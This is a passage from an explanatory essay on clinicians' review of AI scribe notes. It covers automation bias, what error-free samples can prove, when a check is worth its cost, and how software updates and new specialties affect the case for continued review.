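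For this to work, hospitals would have to refuse contracts that cap the vendor's share at a token amount. A large health system may be able to, but a small practice probably can't, so legislators might need to set a minimum share. Vendors would raise their prices to cover the risk, but a vendor that had to pay a third of the $2 million would have a strong reason to make its software prompt the doctor to confirm whether the patient had stopped her apixaban. A compensation fund that pays injured patients without deciding who was at fault would be quicker for the patient, but it would give nobody a reason to fix the scribe unless vendors with more errors paid more into it.

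## How checking changes from pilot to routine use

Doctors keep more of an AI scribe's text as they gain experience with it, much as the clinicians at Erasmus MC predicted. But nobody has shown that the drafts become accurate enough to justify this. Doctors may make fewer corrections because the drafts improve or because they read them less carefully, and it isn't clear from the published studies which is happening. Several of the studies also ended after a few weeks, too soon to show what happens once the software is in routine use.

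### What the clinicians at Erasmus MC expected

Most of the eleven clinicians in the first round of interviews expected a new system to make mistakes, so Dannenberg concluded that validation mattered "especially at the start". He designed the system on the same assumption and wanted a later version to learn from clinicians' edits, so that they would have less and less to change. The prototype stored the data for this but did not learn from it.

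Six of the eleven, all doctors, tried an improved prototype in May 2024. They could open each topic and see which part of the conversation it came from. Clinicians had asked for something like this in the first round, but the six now considered it helpful rather than essential, and some expected people to stop using it once they trusted the system. But they thought the list of source sentences containing numbers was important for checking a summary.

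These were guesses about software that nobody had used at work. The doctors tried it on a made-up consultation. Dannenberg also asked them to write their own test conversation, but none did. The surgeon who had expected checking to fade with experience did not take part in the second round.

### What happened when doctors used scribes for longer

In the English Midlands, clinicians were still correcting drafts heavily a few weeks into a pilot that ran from May to September 2025. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* evaluates the pilot through interviews with 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries and managers. Many clinicians spent a lot of time between appointments cutting unnecessary detail, reorganising the text and adding missing information such as doses. Some family doctors gave up on the scribe built into the record system, and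 no participant wanted to extend its use to everyone yet. The evaluators say the pilot was too short to show whether the effort would be worthwhile later.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study from Erasmus MC's department of general practice, observed twelve family doctors and trainees for two days before they had a scribe. The doctors then had two weeks to practise with it, and an observer timed them for another two days during the following two weeks. Paperwork took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe, including the time spent reviewing and editing, but the doctors still adjusted nearly every summary.

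The doctors did get slightly faster at paperwork, by about one second with each further consultation. That would add up to about 23 seconds over the roughly 22 consultations each doctor had with the scribe on the observed days. The trend was not statistically significant, and the researchers don't know whether it would have continued.

More worryingly, notes written with the scribe contained about 20% fewer symptoms and measurements, a category that included physical examination findings. Doctors often didn't say these findings aloud, so they had to type them in afterwards. Van Linschoten and colleagues suspect that the doctors put less effort into this part because the scribe had already written the rest, and warn that editing the notes by hand may not be an adequate safeguard. A single researcher counted the details, and nobody compared the notes with a correct version. But if their explanation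 is right, doctors can start relying on a scribe too much within a month, while they are still editing almost everything it writes.

The best data on longer use come from the US. The working paper *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied 1,868 physicians in a health network that introduced Abridge's scribe between May 2024 and November 2025. Physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-written note in months two to five than in their first month, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve. Their note-writing time also kept falling after the first three months.

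When physicians used the AI's text, they left 80–90% of it unchanged, even at the beginning, so they don't seem to have gone through an early period of heavy rewriting. This doesn't show how closely they checked the text, because a physician can read a sentence carefully and decide to leave it alone.

Aslim and colleagues call the trend "deepening reliance" and interpret it favourably, as physicians learning to work with the scribe. They may be right, but they did not measure accuracy. On average, physicians kept the AI note from only 29% of sessions, presumably choosing the better drafts. As they kept more notes, they also accepted a slightly larger share of the text, even though the additional notes might be expected to include weaker drafts that needed more editing. The drafts may have improved, or the physicians may have become less demanding.

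They also had more to check. The average physician went from about 20 AI notes in the first month to nearly 80 a month after a year. The network's physicians also used some of the time they saved to see five or six more patients a month.

Averages can hide large differences between doctors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), which compared drafts with final notes, found a group of 28 heavy editors (13.5%) who seem to have restructured the drafts completely. If a few doctors like these stopped editing, a hospital's average amount of editing could fall even if everyone else edited as much as before.

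### Why doctors might make fewer corrections

A clinic can't tell by counting corrections whether its AI scribe is making fewer errors or its doctors are catching fewer of them. In a hypothetical clinic, the scribe makes 100 errors in its first month and the doctors correct 50. A year later, with the same number of patients, they correct 25 a month. If the drafts now contain 50 errors a month, the doctors still catch half, and 25 remain in the signed notes. If the drafts still contain 100 errors, the doctors catch a quarter, and 75 remain.

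| Why doctors make fewer corrections | Errors in drafts | Share of errors corrected | Errors in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has improved | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
| Doctors have adapted their speech or templates | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
| Doctors read less carefully | Same | Lower | More |

To find out, the clinic would have to compare a sample of signed notes and their drafts with the recordings. To tell whether the software has improved or doctors have adapted to it, the clinic could compare new and experienced users in the same month, when both have the same version. If the experienced users' drafts contain fewer errors, they have probably learned how to get better results.

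Doctors' corrections don't necessarily improve the software. Abridge's models do not learn automatically from edits, and there is good reason to be cautious about training on them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse edits to 30,000 notes drafted by a commercial scribe. They estimate in *Actionable Feedback* that more than 45% of the edited notes included a change that the scribe's source material didn't support. A doctor might, for example, add a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit, and a model that learns from such edits may learn to make up test results.

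Jeong and colleagues then tested this with simulated edits to discharge summaries. Models trained on all the edits added more unsupported content, while models trained only on suitable edits largely avoided the problem. The researchers have ties to Abridge and did not test real edits, but Dannenberg's plan for a system that learns from its users could still have made the summaries less accurate unless he filtered the edits first.

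The 45% figure also shows why a drop in editing can be a bad sign even if the scribe makes no mistakes. A doctor who stops adding what the scribe couldn't hear will make fewer edits, and her notes will be less complete. This may have happened to the examination findings in the Dutch study.

Frequent editing also doesn't show that doctors are checking well. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians oversaw an AI system that drafted notes and plans, and they saw a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the time. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits, although the physicians consistently corrected made-up statements.

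Users in the Midlands adapted to the scribe by saying their findings and reasoning aloud so that the software would record them. One family doctor talked "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt robotic, while others thought that explaining their reasoning was good practice anyway. This can improve the drafts without any change to the software, but the improvement depends on how the doctor speaks, so a temporary replacement using the same scribe may get worse notes.

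Changing the templates was harder. Clinicians wanted to adjust the instructions that tell the model what to write, but the supplier had to validate and test each change to the built-in scribe. The delays frustrated them, but the testing had a purpose, since a new instruction can introduce errors that earlier tests did not cover.

The remaining explanation is automation bias, which time savings can't rule out. Melnick, Bates and colleagues studied clinicians at five American academic institutions that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Those who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. They may have saved more time because they had more practice, or because they read the notes faster and less carefully.

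### From tests on old records to sampling

A hospital could reduce checking in stages and move to the next one only when it has evidence that the summaries are good enough.

| Stage | What people check | Use with AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Clinicians compare drafts with past or invented cases | San Diego, Ontario and Careology's cancer app |
| Full review | The clinician checks every draft before relying on it | The usual rule for visit notes |
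| Full review with audit | The clinician checks every draft, and someone else checks a sample of signed notes | NHS England tells organisations to audit |
| Sampling | Someone checks a sample, and clinicians don't have to read the rest | None of the health systems above reports doing this |

In Careology's test, nineteen hospital staff and other evaluators read summaries and compared them with the patients' data. One problem was that a summary did not make clear which dates it covered, so old information could look current. Ahmad and colleagues planned a second test with experts before launch, which is sensible because fixes may cause new errors.

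Review can stay just as thorough when a tool moves into routine use. Included Health, an American telehealth company, added its own scribe to its record system in November 2024. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) reports that more than 540 clinicians had used it, and that the company still required them to review and edit every note thoroughly.

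The company also relied on the rule that clinicians must review the notes when it judged the scribe. It treated their final versions as correct and measured how closely the drafts matched them. In one section, the drafts were on average only 4% longer than the final versions. But if a clinician submitted a draft without reading it, the draft would count as a perfect match, so less careful reading would make the scribe look more accurate.

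An audit avoids this problem if the auditor can compare the note with what people said. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, recordings and transcripts last 30 days, so an auditor could not check a six-week-old note against them. The hospital would have to draw its sample at least once a month or keep the sampled recordings longer.

Checking only a sample of notes, instead of reviewing every one, would be a much bigger step. If a hospital checks 5% of its notes at random, it can estimate how many contain errors, but it can correct only about 5% of the errors. Patients whose notes weren't checked are no safer unless the hospital uses what it learns to fix the software.

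None of the professional rules discussed earlier sets an error rate below which clinicians may stop checking, though other regulators or hospitals may have set one. Even the more flexible rules would probably not excuse a doctor who stopped reading her notes altogether.

### What 300 notes without an error can prove

A hospital that wants to relax its checks might run a trial and find no serious errors in 300 notes, but the true rate of such errors could still be about 1%.

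If a share *p* of all notes contain a serious error, and errors in different notes are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 notes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 notes therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For large samples with no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

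The table applies this to the surgeon's suggestion that checking might fade after ten uses or a thousand. It assumes 26 patients a day, as in earlier examples.

| Notes without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Working days for one doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Less than half a day |
| 300 | 1% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 38 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 231 |

If a doctor checks ten notes and finds no serious errors, a quarter of all notes could still contain one. A thousand notes without a serious error would be much better evidence, but the doctor would need about a year of such notes to show that fewer than one in 2,000 has a serious error.

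These limits also assume that reviewers find every error. If they catch only half, 300 notes with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 2%. If they catch a quarter, as some physicians did with planted errors in messages, the limit is 4%. A doctor's impression that her scribe hasn't made a mistake for weeks is therefore weak evidence, particularly if she has begun to skim. Reviewers in a trial need the recording and enough time to check the notes against it.

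### When a check is worth two minutes

Even a perfectly measured error rate doesn't settle whether to keep checking, because that also depends on how much harm the errors do. Reviewing a note is worthwhile when

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm it would cause > cost of the review.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of notes contain a serious error, the doctor catches half of these errors, and each one missed would take up 400 minutes of patients' and staff time in extra appointments, tests and corrections. Reading a note then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 400 = 2 minutes, so the review is worth up to two minutes of the doctor's time. Finding 300 notes without an error would not justify ending the review, because a 1% error rate would still be plausible.

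If only one note in 2,000 had a serious error, the same calculation would justify six seconds of checking per note. But a mistake that led to a stroke would be far worse than losing 400 minutes. If we counted it as 40,000 minutes, even the rarer error would justify a ten-minute review. Minutes are a crude measure of disability, but the example shows why an error rate that is acceptable for a physiotherapy note may be unacceptable for a list of blood thinners.

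The calculation can also show which parts of a note are worth checking. Suppose half of the serious errors are in the medication list, which takes 20 seconds to check, and the other half are spread through text that takes 100 seconds. With the original figures, checking either part is worth one minute, so the medication list is clearly worth checking, while checking the rest takes more time than it saves. A hospital that wanted shorter reviews could cut back on checking the rest of the note first and continue to check the medication list.

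A review is less worthwhile when the doctor is less likely to catch errors. If she caught a quarter of them instead of half, reading the note would be worth only one minute. That could be a reason to stop reviewing notes, but it might be better to help her catch more errors.

### When to start again

The evidence from 300 notes applies only to the version of the software that wrote them. An update may improve most notes and make others worse. In another invented example, an update cuts the rate of serious errors from 1% to 0.7% in 95% of a hospital's notes but raises it to 3% in the other 5%, which all come from one clinic. The overall rate falls to about 0.8%, so the hospital sees an improvement even though the rate at that clinic has tripled.

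Vendors do test updates. According to Aslim and colleagues, Abridge has clinicians compare notes from the new and current models without knowing which is which. If the new model does better, a small group of trained users gets it first, and their feedback determines whether the company releases it more widely. The process is sensible, but a test across many customers may not include enough notes from one hospital's stroke clinic. Hospitals also need to know when the model is updated, which is hard if the product has no visible version number.

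Switching vendors is a larger change. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added words that express uncertainty, such as "possibly", more often than they removed them. The pattern differed between vendors and between individual specialties. A doctor who has learned to correct overconfident wording in one vendor's drafts may not know what to look for in another's.

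New specialties also need their own evidence, which can take a long time to collect. In the American network, primary care physicians reached about 80–100 AI notes a month each, while other physicians reached 20–25. At those rates, a primary care physician would produce 300 notes in three or four months, but a specialist would need a year or more. If the hospital combined everyone's notes, primary care would dominate the results and could hide problems in other specialties.

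The same applies to languages. The Dutch doctors found that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages, so a scribe that works well in Dutch and in Turkish may still write worse summaries for a patient who uses both. Abridge supports more than 50 specialties and 28 languages, or at least 1,400 combinations. No hospital will test 300 notes for each, which would take 420,000 notes, so a doctor who starts using a scribe in an unfamiliar combination should read its drafts as closely as she did in her first week with it.

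Hospitals can easily overlook new staff. A doctor who joins three years after a hospital introduced an AI scribe hasn't seen its early mistakes and may adopt her colleagues' relaxed habits straight away. The hospital could give her a few drafts with planted errors to check before she uses the scribe with patients.

### Why a duty to review may outlast frequent errors

A doctor spends two minutes checking a summary, but her patient suffers most of the harm if she skips the check. She may therefore stop reading carefully long before doing so is in her patients' interest. A professional duty to review summaries counteracts this, provided she has time to carry it out.

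Review also lets the hospital see whether errors are still rare. If everyone stopped reading the drafts after a year with few errors, an update could make them worse without anyone noticing. Regular audits could provide the same information without requiring every doctor to read every line, so this is a reason to continue some checking more than a reason to keep full review indefinitely.

The main argument against continuing to require careful review is that doctors may not do it. If nearly all drafts are correct and doctors sign them in six seconds, the rule gives patients and other clinicians false reassurance. It would be more honest to define a shorter check, such as confirming the medications, allergies and plan, and to audit the rest. The doctor would still be responsible for the whole note.

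Patients could help check the summaries. In Dannenberg's second round, one or two doctors suggested showing the summary to the patient, who could make sure the doctor hadn't forgotten or changed anything. Patients know what they said, and they may be more alert to errors because they haven't spent months reading drafts that were nearly always correct. Jose Saucedo's lawsuit began after he read his own patient notes. But patients may not know whether a dose is right, and some are too ill to read a summary.
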